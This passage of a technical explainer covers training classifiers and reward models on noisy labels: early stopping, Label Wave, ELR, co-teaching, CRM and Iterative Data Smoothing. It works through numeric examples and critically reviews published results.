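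They also show that this takes few labels. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% probability that a classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its accuracy on the whole noisy distribution by at most 4.8 points. They call this bound very tight, but it applies to accuracy on noisy labels. At 30% noise, each point of measured accuracy corresponds to 2.5 points of true accuracy, so the possible error grows to 12 points. If measured accuracy is 60%, the best estimate of true accuracy is 75%, but the bound only guarantees at least 63%.

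Comparing two checkpoints on the same held-out pairs is easier, because the checkpoints agree on most pairs. Label noise still raises the number of pairs needed by roughly the same factor as in training, 1/(1 − 2ε)². A developer with few held-out pairs may therefore stop somewhat too early or too late by chance.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proposes stopping training when accuracy on a noisy validation set begins to decline. Many studies of label noise instead report the best accuracy a network reached on a clean test set at any point in training, but a developer without clean labels could not identify the checkpoint that achieved it. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore also reports the test accuracy of the checkpoint that noisy validation would have selected.

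The argument fails when raters make consistent mistakes. Suppose they wrongly choose the longer answer in 20% of pairs and label the rest correctly. If training first produced a model that always picks the better answer and later one that copies the raters, validation accuracy on the raters' held-out labels would rise from 80% to 100% while true accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. A developer following the rule would therefore keep training past the more accurate model.

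The error rate is only 20%, but the chance of an error depends on the lengths of the answers, and the proof assumes it does not. More held-out pairs labeled by the same raters would not help, because they would only measure agreement with those raters more precisely.

### Stopping without held-out data

Holding out data also leaves less for training. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, Yuan and colleagues got 80.3% accuracy when they held out 5% of the training data to choose the checkpoint, and 77.4% when they held out 30%.

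The Label Wave method trains on the whole dataset. After each epoch, it counts how many training examples the network classifies differently than it did an epoch earlier. This number falls at first as the network settles on the shared patterns. It rises when the network starts fitting wrong labels, which also disturbs its predictions on other examples. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and keeps the checkpoint from the first local minimum of the smoothed count.

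On the same noisy CIFAR-10 data, this checkpoint was 81.6% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the best one in the run. The gap stayed below one point in nearly every setting Yuan and colleagues tried, including images that people had mislabeled. Label Wave does not work when there is very little noise, or when another method already prevents the disturbance, because the count then has no clear minimum. They point out that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases.

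### How ELR works

ELR is meant to let the network go on learning from correct labels after the point where early stopping would have ended training. Liu and colleagues, whose proof of early learning inspired the method, add one term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labeled class. The Bradley–Terry loss is cross-entropy with two options. In the second term, p is the network's list of class probabilities for an example, and t is a target list that summarizes the network's earlier predictions for the same example. The product ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the two lists class by class and adds the results, so it is large when both strongly favour the same class. The sum runs over all n examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

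Suppose there are only two classes, "cat" and "truck", and a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck". Early in training the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and so does the target. If the network then memorized the label and gave "truck" 0.9 instead, cross-entropy would fall by 2.20, from 2.30 to 0.11. But ⟨p, t⟩ would drop from 0.82 to 0.18, which would raise log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) by 1.52. With λ = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10 with labels replaced uniformly at random, this adds 4.55 to the loss, so memorizing the label would increase the total.

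The targets come from a running average:

new target = β · old target + (1 − β) · current prediction

With β = 0.7, each new target is 70% the old target and 30% the latest prediction. The network sees each image once per epoch, so after ten epochs the old target has only about 3% of its original weight, and the CIFAR-10 training runs lasted 120 epochs. The average alone would soon lose what the network learned early. The penalty preserves it by keeping the predictions, which feed into the average, from changing much. Liu and colleagues confirmed that both parts are necessary. When they computed the targets the same way but left out the penalty, the targets eventually fitted the wrong labels. When they kept the penalty but used only the latest prediction as the target, accuracy at 60% noise dropped to 38%.

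### Why correct labels keep pulling and wrong ones stop

In ordinary training the mislabeled examples eventually take over, and Liu and colleagues calculated how the penalty changes this. The gradient for each example contains the term p − y + λg, where y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others, and for each class c

g_c = p_c · (⟨p, t⟩ − t_c) / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative g_c raises the network's score for class c. The value of g_c is negative when the target for class c is higher than the average target across classes, weighted by the network's current probabilities. The penalty therefore raises the score of the class to which the network has given the highest probability so far.

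With two classes and a target equal to the current prediction, the penalty pushes towards "cat" with a strength of λ(p − ½), where p is the probability of "cat". For λ = 3 this gives:

| Probability of "cat" | Label | Push from the label | Push from the penalty | Total push towards "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | cat | +0.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| 0.9 | truck | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | truck | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
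| 0.1 | cat | +0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

In the first row, a correct label that would otherwise have almost no effect continues to have a strong one. In the second, the penalty more than cancels the effect of a wrong label. Liu and colleagues found the same two results when they tracked these terms while training on CIFAR-10.

The other two rows show where the method can go wrong. If the network gives "cat" a probability of only 60%, the wrong label still outweighs the penalty. At this λ, the probability has to exceed 75% before the penalty outweighs the label. The last row could represent the hairless cat, whose label is correct but gets a very low probability from the network early in training. The penalty cancels this label just as it cancels a wrong one, because it depends only on what the network has predicted.

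### Why a more obvious penalty fails

A more familiar way to keep a network close to its earlier predictions is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Liu and colleagues found that this did not prevent memorization. A larger λ delayed it, but the network first overfitted its initial guesses, including the wrong ones, and then memorized the wrong labels.

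The KL penalty pushes the prediction towards the target's exact value, with a strength of λ(t − p). For the cat labeled "truck", t and p both start at 0.9, so the penalty is zero and the label begins to pull the prediction down unopposed. If the target stayed at 0.9, the two forces would balance at a probability of 0.675 for "cat" (with λ = 3). But the target follows the prediction down. Once it reaches 0.675, the balance moves to 0.51 and then to 0.38, by which point the network favours "truck".

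The KL penalty can even counteract correct labels. As the network becomes more confident about a correctly labeled cat, the target lags behind because it averages past predictions, so the penalty pulls the network's confidence back down. ELR avoids both problems because it pushes the prediction toward the class the target favours, even when the prediction and the target are equal.

### What ELR+ adds

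ELR depends on good targets, and a network that computes its own targets will repeat its mistakes. Liu and colleagues made three additions to reduce this problem and called the result ELR+.

The first is weight averaging, which computes the targets with a running average of the network's weights. This averaged network changes more smoothly than the one in training. The second is another network, trained at the same time from a different starting point, with each network supplying the other's targets. If one network mistakes the hairless cat for something else, the other may not. The third is mixup, which trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

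Adding mixup, weight averaging and a second network to ELR raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 93.7% at 40% label noise, and from 72.5% to 88.6% at 80%. Most of the gain at 80% seems to come from mixup, which reached 81.4% alone, compared with 76.5% for weight averaging alone and 73.5% for the second network alone. The second network helped more when combined with weight averaging, raising accuracy from 76.5% to 80.1%. ELR+ also combines both networks' predictions at test time, which may explain part of its advantage.

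### Selecting or correcting labels instead

Another method, small-loss selection, uses early predictions to decide which labels to trust. It treats examples with a low loss early in training as correctly labeled and trains on those. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.05 for each of two cat photographs. The method keeps the one labeled "cat", which has a loss of 0.1, and drops the one labeled "truck", which has a loss of 3.0.

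The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists two measures of how well such a selection works. Label precision is the share of selected examples whose labels are correct, and label recall is the share of correctly labeled examples that the method selects. Suppose 70 of 100 labels are correct and the method selects 60 examples, 57 of them correctly labeled. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 81%. The 13 correctly labeled examples it misses will tend to be the hard ones.

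Liu and colleagues object that small-loss selection picks examples the network already gets nearly right. The network learns little from them, and they may not be varied enough for it to do well on new data.

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. Co-teaching addresses this by training two networks, each on the low-loss examples the other selects. Another solution is to check each label with a network that wasn't trained on it and so cannot have memorized it. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) splits the data at random, uses cross-validation to find most of the correctly labeled examples, then applies co-teaching to those.

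Label correction keeps the suspicious examples but changes their labels. The new label can be the class the network predicts, the probabilities it assigns to all the classes, or a mixture of the prediction and the original label. Training can then still use the photograph of the cat, which selection would throw away. But when the network is wrong about a correctly labeled example, correction creates a new error. *Mitigating Label Noise Memorization through Data Splitting* reduces the risk of memorization by training one network on each half of the data and correcting each half's labels partly with the other network's predictions.

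DivideMix (2020) combines several of these ideas. It uses two networks, sorts examples by their losses into probably correct and probably wrong, and then applies techniques for learning from partly unlabeled data. ELR is simpler because it neither discards examples nor rewrites labels. When Liu and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10, ELR took 1.1 hours, ELR+ took 2.3, a later version of co-teaching took 4.4, and DivideMix took 5.4.

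### How well does ELR work?

The gains from ELR are large with artificial noise and much smaller on data with naturally occurring errors. Liu and colleagues report these test accuracies:

| Data | Label errors | Ordinary training | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% replaced at random | 81.88% | 89.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% replaced at random | 53.82% | 73.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% changed to one similar class | 42.74% | 73.26% |
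| Clothing1M | Natural, estimated at 38.5% | 69.10% | 72.87% |

In the first two rows, a randomly drawn label can be correct by chance, so "80%" means about 72% of labels were wrong. The figures for ordinary training come from an earlier paper. The 81.88% is almost identical to the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' best checkpoint, so it probably includes the benefit of stopping at a good point. If so, ELR adds the seven-point gain on top of early stopping.

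The label noise in the CIFAR-100 experiment, on photographs in 100 classes, is the closest to randomly flipped preferences because all the mislabeled images in a class got the same wrong label. Ordinary training did badly, while ELR lost less than one point compared with its result at 10% noise. But the errors depended only on the image's class, not on anything else in the image.

Clothing1M contains a million product photographs from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text. The label errors probably follow patterns, for example if shops describe certain jackets as coats, which could explain why ELR gained less than four points. Another possible explanation is that the network started from weights pretrained on another image dataset and trained for only ten epochs, so it may have had less time to memorize errors. The result doesn't separate these explanations. ELR+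 reached 74.81%, about the same as DivideMix's 74.76%.

A student replication suggests that ELR does more than remove noise. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*, Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) found that ELR raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 72.3% to 84.9% at 20% noise, and from 83.8% to 88.9% without added noise. The gain without added noise can hardly come from ignoring wrong labels, so some of the gain at 20% noise may not either. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, however, ELR lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 73.7%.

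ELR still did well in a 2025 comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who tested seven training methods at 40% noise and used Label Wave to choose the checkpoints. ELR came first on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for SOP, a 2022 method. On CIFAR-100, SOP led with 68.5% to ELR's 65.4%. The two methods kept these positions when the label errors depended on image content.

SOP gives every training example an adjustable term that can absorb a wrong label, and training keeps most of these terms near zero. Liu and colleagues explain on ELR's code page that early learning may happen at different times for different examples, especially when errors depend on each example's content, and that SOP can adapt to this. The 2025 comparison left out DivideMix and all methods published after 2022, so it shows that ELR performed well against other methods from its period but not how it compares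 with the newest ones.

### Did the tuning use clean labels?

ELR needs no clean labels for training, but users still have to choose its hyperparameters, λ and β. Liu and colleagues tried several values of each on CIFAR and kept those that worked best on a held-out tenth of the training set. They don't say whether the held-out labels were clean. The CIFAR-100 code adds noise to these labels but also stores the true ones, so they could have tuned on either.

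The choice of λ matters to some degree. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used λ = 3 when labels were replaced at random and λ = 1 when the errors went to particular classes. On CIFAR-100 they used λ = 7. They describe ELR's sensitivity to λ as quite mild, but a reviewer for NeurIPS, where the method was published, called ELR sensitive, and the code page advises tuning λ carefully. On Clothing1M, Liu and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 values of λ and β, so at least there the improvement did not depend on tuning them with clean Clothing1M labels.

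Tuning doesn't need clean labels either when errors are random. The noisy-validation formula applies to any choice between models, so it can rank values of λ as well as checkpoints. But if errors follow a pattern, the value of λ that lets the network learn the pattern will score best on noisy validation data.

The product data in the student replication show how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. Galatolo and colleagues used 63,000 product images from CDON, a Swedish online shop, which estimated that 10 to 20% of its products were in the wrong category. They had no clean labels, so they tuned and tested ELR on the shop's own categories. After they tried hundreds of settings and changed the optimizer, the network agreed with 93.4% of the test labels.

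If the errors were random and as common as the shop believed, even a perfect classifier would have agreed with only 80 to 90% of the labels. The selected categories may have contained fewer errors than the rest of the catalogue, or nearly identical images may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Sellers may also have misfiled similar products in the same way, and the network learned those errors.

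## Do reward models learn in the same order when preferences are flipped at random?

Reward models probably learn in the same order when preferences are flipped at random, but nobody seems to have published the measurement that would settle this for a language reward model. Most experiments with flipped preferences record only the model's final accuracy. The flips often reduce that accuracy only slightly, which could happen because the model learned the shared preference first or because it memorized the flips without much harm.

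### What would count as evidence?

To test this, a researcher would flip a known share of the training pairs at random, train a reward model on the result, and check at regular intervals how often the model scores the original winner higher on the flipped pairs. Du and colleagues made the equivalent measurement for arithmetic, and Baygorrea and Gomes made it for handwritten digits. No published study appears to have made it for a language reward model.

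An image network can get a mislabeled picture wrong without having memorized its label, because it can predict a third class. A reward model chooses between only two responses, so one curve can show both learning and memorization. This curve is the share of flipped pairs on which the model ranks the originally preferred response higher, and it would start near 50%. If the model learns the shared preference first, the curve would rise, then fall towards 0% as the model memorizes the flips. If it memorizes the flips first, the curve would fall from the start.

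The curve's expected peak depends on the dataset. A model that has memorized nothing treats a flipped training pair like a new one, so it should be equally accurate on both. On HH-RLHF, where a reward model trained without added flips might agree with 68% of held-out labels, the curve would peak at about 68%. A model that is 66% accurate on new pairs but only 50% accurate on flipped training pairs has memorized some of the flips, even though its test accuracy is still close to 68%.

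Accuracy on the noisy training labels gives a rougher check for memorization. After five epochs, Baygorrea and Gomes's network agreed with its training labels about as often as those labels were correct, which is what we would expect if it had learned the digits and none of the errors. For a reward model, the formula for noisy validation gives the expected agreement. With 40% of labels flipped, a model that is 68% accurate on unflipped held-out labels and has memorized nothing should agree with 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 54% of its training labels. Much higher agreement would indicate memorization.

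### How much accuracy do random flips cost?

Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that flipping preference labels hardly affected reward models' accuracy until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. This held for different model sizes and datasets. The models did become less confident, with their predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5.

*Aligning to Illusions* reports much the same for HH-RLHF. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small network for processing text, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the preferences flipped and fell to chance only at 50%. Its average margin had already halved at 16.3%. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the margin halved at 32.6%.

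These figures roughly test the earlier calculation, in which the margin settles at log((1 − ε)/ε). If raters get a share e of the pairs wrong, flipping a random share f of the labels brings the total error rate ε to e + (1 − 2e)f. With rater error rates of 18 to 28%, the margin should halve when about 22 to 24% of the labels are flipped. One measured value is below that range and the other is above it, so the calculation gives roughly the right flip rate but doesn't explain why the two models differ.

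*PaTaRM* (2025) compares an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with its own method, which judges answers against written criteria. With half the labels flipped at random, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to chance on RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers to questions about chat, safety and reasoning. PaTaRM stayed much more accurate. Labels carry no information at that noise level, so its remaining accuracy probably comes from what the underlying language model could already do.

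With 10 to 20% of preferences flipped, PaTaRM's best score was higher than with none flipped. The paper suggests that mild noise breaks up superficial shortcuts. This may be right, but the comparison uses each run's highest score, which is partly luck because the scores fluctuate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 for five epochs, so the models had several chances to memorize each label. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% with half of them replaced at random, and 53.2% with all of them replaced. If random labels favour each answer equally often, half of them are still correct, so replacing 50% of labels is equivalent to flipping about 25%.

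None of these results shows what the models learned first. A model can finish with high accuracy because training ended before it memorized the flipped preferences, or because it memorized them without changing how it scores new answers, as Du and colleagues' arithmetic model did.

A model can also finish with low accuracy even if it memorizes nothing, because flipped preferences leave it less to learn from. By the earlier estimate of how many extra pairs are needed to offset noise, HH-RLHF's 161,000 training pairs with 40% flipped would be equivalent to only about 6,400 unflipped ones.

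### Collaborative Reward Modeling

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring the order of learning because they followed individual preference pairs across epochs. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and calculated each pair's average loss, how much its loss varied between epochs, and how often the model agreed with its label. They then sorted the pairs into three groups.

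| Group | Loss across epochs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Low and steady | The rater prefers advice to use a bin over "I don't really care what you do with your trash" |
| Non-robust | High, and the model usually disagrees with the label | The rater prefers tips on hiding evidence over a refusal |
| Ambiguous | Varies a lot, and the model agrees about half the time | A user is marrying his sister, and both replies congratulate him |

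Most pairs were robust. The team trained a separate reward model on pairs from each group, then used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with the robust pairs gave better answers than the one trained with the full dataset, while those trained with the ambiguous or non-robust pairs did much worse. Leaving out pairs that are hard to fit can help, at least on this dataset.

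The grouping doesn't show whether the model learned correct labels first. Nobody knew which of HH-RLHF's own labels were wrong, and an average over epochs mixes early and late training. If the model at first ranked a mislabeled pair correctly and later memorized the wrong label, the pair's loss would start high and end low. This large variation would place it among the ambiguous pairs, along with the near-ties.

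In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary training with their own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which adapts co-teaching to preferences. CRM trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model ranks the pairs by how far it scores the labeled winner above the loser, and the other model trains on the top-ranked pairs.

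Each model keeps a share of pairs equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. With 40% flips and a batch of 64 pairs, each passes along 38. A developer therefore has to guess the noise rate, although keeping 70 to 90% of pairs gave competitive results. When Zhang and colleagues let a model select its own training pairs, it did worse, which they attribute to the model reinforcing its own mistakes.

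CRM also sorts the whole dataset by margin at every epoch, largest first, which can work against selection. If the sorting were perfect and 40% of labels were flipped, the first 60% of batches would contain only correct labels and the rest only flipped ones. Keeping 60% of every batch would then retain 36 correct and 24 flipped pairs out of every 100, so 40% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. But removing the sorting lowered accuracy, so the real sorting must be far from perfect or must help in some other way.

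These are the accuracies of models trained on HH-RLHF:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training, HH-RLHF test | CRM, HH-RLHF test | Ordinary training, RewardBench | CRM, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.05% | 72.39% | 66.53% | 77.63% |
| 20% | 66.47% | 70.43% | 65.78% | 76.19% |
| 40% | 59.99% | 61.12% | 64.42% | 74.36% |

Selecting pairs by margin removes flips only if the model tends to give flipped pairs lower margins than correct ones at the time of selection, so a benefit from selection would be indirect evidence that the model learns the shared preference first. But CRM's advantage on the HH-RLHF test shrinks from 4.3 points without added flips to 1.1 points with 40%, when it should grow with the noise if CRM mainly worked by removing those flips. Zhang and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF already contains errors, which could explain the gain at 0%. That gain could also come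 from dropping difficult pairs whose labels are correct.

The ten-point gain on RewardBench at 40% flips overstates the improvement. Reasoning rose from 72.49 to 86.15% and ordinary chat from 81.43 to 85.20%, but safety fell from 71.19 to 68.87% and difficult chat from 44.08 to 34.92%. The plain average of the four categories rises only from 67.3 to 68.8%. No single weighting of these four scores produces both overall figures the paper reports, so they must be averages of something else or contain a mistake.

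The reasoning score is also an odd measure of what a model learned from HH-RLHF. With ordinary training, it rose from 63.62% without flips to 72.49% with 40% of preferences flipped. Weakening these preferences seems to have helped the model judge reasoning, perhaps because raters of everyday conversations reward things that matter little in mathematics or code.

The UltraFeedback results contain a clearer error. The RewardBench scores for ordinary training with 40% flips are identical in every category to those for HH-RLHF without flips. Somebody probably copied the wrong row, so CRM's apparent gain on UltraFeedback at 40% flips can't be trusted.

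Flips may do more damage once a reward model is in use. In a simulation with 30% flips, Zhang and colleagues trained one language model against a noisy reward model and another against a clean one. A separate reward model, standing in for human judges, scored both. The language model trained with clean rewards kept improving on this score, while the other's score declined late in training.

### Does a high loss mean that a label is wrong?

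Small-loss selection assumes that reward models learn correct preferences before flipped ones, but in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments with ordinary training, a high loss was only a weak sign that a pair had been flipped. On Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, the losses of correct and flipped pairs overlapped so much that the two were hard to tell apart. CRM separated them visibly, but part of this separation may result from excluding pairs from training. If the models never train on a pair, they can't memorize its label, so its loss is likely to stay high whether or not the label is wrong.

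*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) measured a similar overlap in direct preference optimization (DPO). Its method uses each pair's margin to estimate whether the label is flipped. With 20% of labels corrupted, the method rated a flipped pair as more likely to be mislabeled than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, and 100 of 500 pairs were flipped, the 100 most suspicious pairs would include only about 42 flipped ones. Removing these 100 pairs would lower the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 14%, but reversing their labels would raise it to 23%. The real figures may be somewhat better, because some of the unflipped pairs that look suspicious had wrong labels originally. Cho and colleagues also weight the possible corrections by how confident the method is, rather than reversing labels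 outright.

Two experiments that reversed whole groups of labels gave different results. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University reversed the labels of the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest average margins, and their reward model improved. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss before training with DPO, and it didn't help. To keep memorization from affecting the losses, they calculated each pair's loss with models that had not trained on that pair.

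Both results make sense if the datasets differ. Reversing a group of labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. HH-RLHF probably meets this condition at the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels it checked. Gao and colleagues used a small dataset known for its high quality. Suppose that 15% of its labels were wrong and all of these were among the 40% with the highest loss. Only 37.5% of the reversed labels would have been wrong to begin with, and reversing them would have raised the dataset's error rate from 15% to 25%. The experiment therefore shows that most high-loss labels were correct, but it doesn't rule out that the wrong labels had high losses.

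Gao and colleagues conclude that many high-loss pairs are too difficult for the model. They recorded the training step at which a model learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs as labeled. The order was very consistent across runs, even with different training data and models. This is close to the missing measurement, but they flipped no labels, so it shows only that models learn easy pairs before difficult ones.

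Errors are also more common on some kinds of pair than on others. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that raters will rarely choose an answer that uses 2 PM when the user asked to reschedule something for 10 AM, but will disagree much more when one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy. They argue that loss-based methods usually assume the same error rate for all pairs. They note that the error rate for each kind of answer generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so their method uses a small set of clean labels.

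### What does early learning mean in a single epoch?

Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". It gives no curve or figures for the collapse and doesn't say whether memorizing wrong labels caused it. Memorizing correct labels can also distort the scores of new answers.

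Cohere responded by training the reward model in two stages. The model first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, which several other reward models had relabeled together, and then trained on about 350,000 better ones. Cohere also used soft labels, which set the target probability of winning below 1. The target was 0.999 for the most trusted pairs, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9, and 0.5 for trusted ties. Once a pair's margin reaches its target, training on that pair no longer widens it.

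Reward models are commonly trained for one epoch, but some are trained for longer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used one epoch for a model with 8 billion parameters and two for smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues used two epochs, and the HelpSteer2 models reached 84.3% on RewardBench after five. A second epoch evidently doesn't ruin every reward model. Learning rate, model size and the amount of data could all explain the difference, but Cohere's description is too short to compare them.

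When no pair repeats, the model can't have memorized a pair's label before training on it. Each update is therefore based on predictions for new data, and on average it moves the model towards what noisy labels in general favour. With random flips and enough data, the model still learns the right preferences, but with smaller margins. Training for one epoch thus works much like early stopping, with the size of the dataset determining when training ends.

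Memorization is still possible in one epoch, because a single update on a pair shifts the model towards that pair's label. A researcher could detect this by scoring each flipped pair just before the model trains on it and again at the end of the epoch. If accuracy on the flipped pairs ends up below accuracy on new pairs, the model has memorized some flips after seeing them once. Large batches should weaken this effect. Cohere's first stage used batches of 1,024, so each pair had a sixteenth of the weight it would have in a batch of 64.

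Some text also repeats within an epoch. HH-RLHF's raters compared two replies at every turn of a conversation, so several pairs can share the same opening. A model might learn to associate an unusual opening with a particular label, although independent flips would partly cancel out across those pairs.

### How might pretraining, low-rank fine-tuning and model size change the order?

Pretraining could speed up both phases. It makes shared preferences easier to find, and it lets the model tell individual texts apart from the start, which should make their labels easier to memorize. A pretrained reward model may therefore go through both phases in one or two epochs, whereas a small image network took 20.

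*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how much the starting model can matter, although it studied reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, not reward models. The experiment replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science but did worse at 50% on problems about graphs. Llama also did worse at 50%, and it fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones. A reward model's early-learning phase might likewise be long on familiar topics and nearly absent on unfamiliar ones.

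*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) concludes that reward models trained on human preferences memorize high-margin pairs in particular, whereas in the simple calculation, pairs with negative margins have the most influence on training. The paper suggests that the Bradley–Terry loss may play a part and calls for more research on it.

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. With fewer numbers to adjust, the model may memorize individual pairs more slowly. It could probably still memorize many of the labels, because each label is only a choice between two responses and this one correction has more adjustable numbers than HH-RLHF has training pairs.

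Larger models seem to learn more from difficult pairs. When Gao and colleagues added pairs from easiest to hardest, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with 64% of the data and a 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. But Liu and Lu found that larger networks memorized faster in modular addition. If both findings carry over, a larger reward model would rank more flipped pairs correctly at its peak and begin to memorize them sooner, so a developer would have less time to stop training.

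## Can a reward model's earlier predictions correct its own training labels?

When label errors are random, a reward model's earlier predictions can correct many of them. Several methods that do this have beaten ordinary training on artificially noisy preferences. Papers on noisy preferences cite early-learning regularization (ELR), but nobody seems to have tested it on a reward model. All these methods can also override correct labels that look unusual, and average accuracy can rise even as accuracy on those cases falls.

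### What would ELR do to a preference pair?

With only two answers, ELR's penalty takes a simple form. Let p be the model's probability that answer A wins, and t the running average of its earlier values for the same pair. The penalty is

λ · log(1 − pt − (1 − p)(1 − t))

Suppose p and t are both 0.8 and λ is 3. The penalty then adds −0.9 to the gradient on A's margin over B, which pushes the margin up. The Bradley–Terry loss adds −0.2 if A is labeled the winner and +0.8 if B is. If A is truly better, the correct label gives a total of −1.1 and the wrong label gives −0.1, so the model keeps learning from the correct label and the wrong one has little effect.

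The penalty also has a side effect that matters more for reward models than for image classifiers. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary training stops raising the shared margin at p = 0.70. With ELR, if t has caught up with p, the average gradient is

p − (1 − ε) − λ(p − ½)

where ε is the share of flipped labels. At p = 0.70 and λ = 3 this is still −0.6, so the margin continues to grow. In fact it never settles for any λ above 2ε. The model would become nearly certain of preferences that 30% of the labels contradict, and its probabilities would no longer say how often raters agree. Larger scores would also weaken the penalty for drifting during reinforcement learning, unless the developer scaled them back down.

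Near-ties would be affected most. For the two similar replies about a running routine, p starts near one half, where the penalty is close to zero, so the label determines which way the margin moves. The penalty then reinforces that direction, and the model can become nearly certain of a preference that one rater chose arbitrarily.

ELR also needs to train on each pair more than once, because the target t averages the model's earlier predictions for that pair, and a reward model trained for one epoch has none. A developer could instead compute t with a running average of the model's weights, as ELR+ does.

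### Iterative Data Smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), the closest method with a published test on reward models, replaces the labels instead of adding a penalty. Reward models often get worse after one epoch, which the paper attributes to answers that are rarely compared in the data.

Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning its comparison. If it wins, raising its score always lowers the loss, so with enough training the reward model scores it above the best answer.

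Stopping early avoids this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all answers start with equal scores, one training step on the whole dataset ranks them by their wins minus their losses. The first answer has about 460 more wins than losses, while the third has at most one more.

Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) tries to keep this advantage while training for longer. Each label starts as 1 for the recorded winner, and after every epoch IDS mixes in the model's prediction:

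new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted probability

The language experiments used β = 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.2 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.44, so the next epoch trains the model slightly towards the other answer. If the model gives it 0.8, the label falls only to 0.86. After three epochs, the original label makes up less than 3% of the updated label.

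A short calculation shows how this limits memorization. Suppose training moves a margin m at speed a, while labels move towards the predictions at speed β. If a share μ of the labels favour A, then for small steps both stop moving when

σ(m) + (β/a) · m = μ

When 70% of labels support a shared preference and a is 100 times β, the margin settles at 0.81, close to the 0.85 that ordinary training reaches. For a feature found in only one pair, where a is a tenth of β and the single label counts as μ = 1, the margin stops at 0.05, whereas ordinary training would raise it without limit. Using IDS therefore doesn't require knowing the noise rate, but β has to lie between the speeds at which the model learns shared and individual features.

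Zhu and colleagues reach a less encouraging result. They prove that the method can settle only when all answers have equal scores, so they rely on suitable step sizes to keep it away from that point. But their equations seem to move labels the wrong way for comparisons that the weaker answer won. In their algorithm as written, nothing changes once the labels match the predictions, even if the scores differ.

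The test of IDS used HH-RLHF, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human raters. Its scores set the probability that each answer would win, and a random draw decided the label. Smaller reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters then learned from these labels. With ordinary training, the loss on new pairs began to rise after one or two epochs, while with IDS it kept falling until it levelled off.

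Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better rankings, because a model can also lower its loss by being less confident. More convincing evidence comes from training a language model against each method's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The true reward began to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with IDS. Both methods had a well-chosen stopping point, so IDS must have helped in some way beyond early stopping.

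The team also restored the best checkpoint after each epoch, because one round of bad labels could harm the model. IDS therefore needs held-out labels, although noisy labels should be enough if their errors are random. The experiment was designed to have only random errors, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in real human preferences may also contribute to overfitting.

### Correcting the labels that raters actually gave

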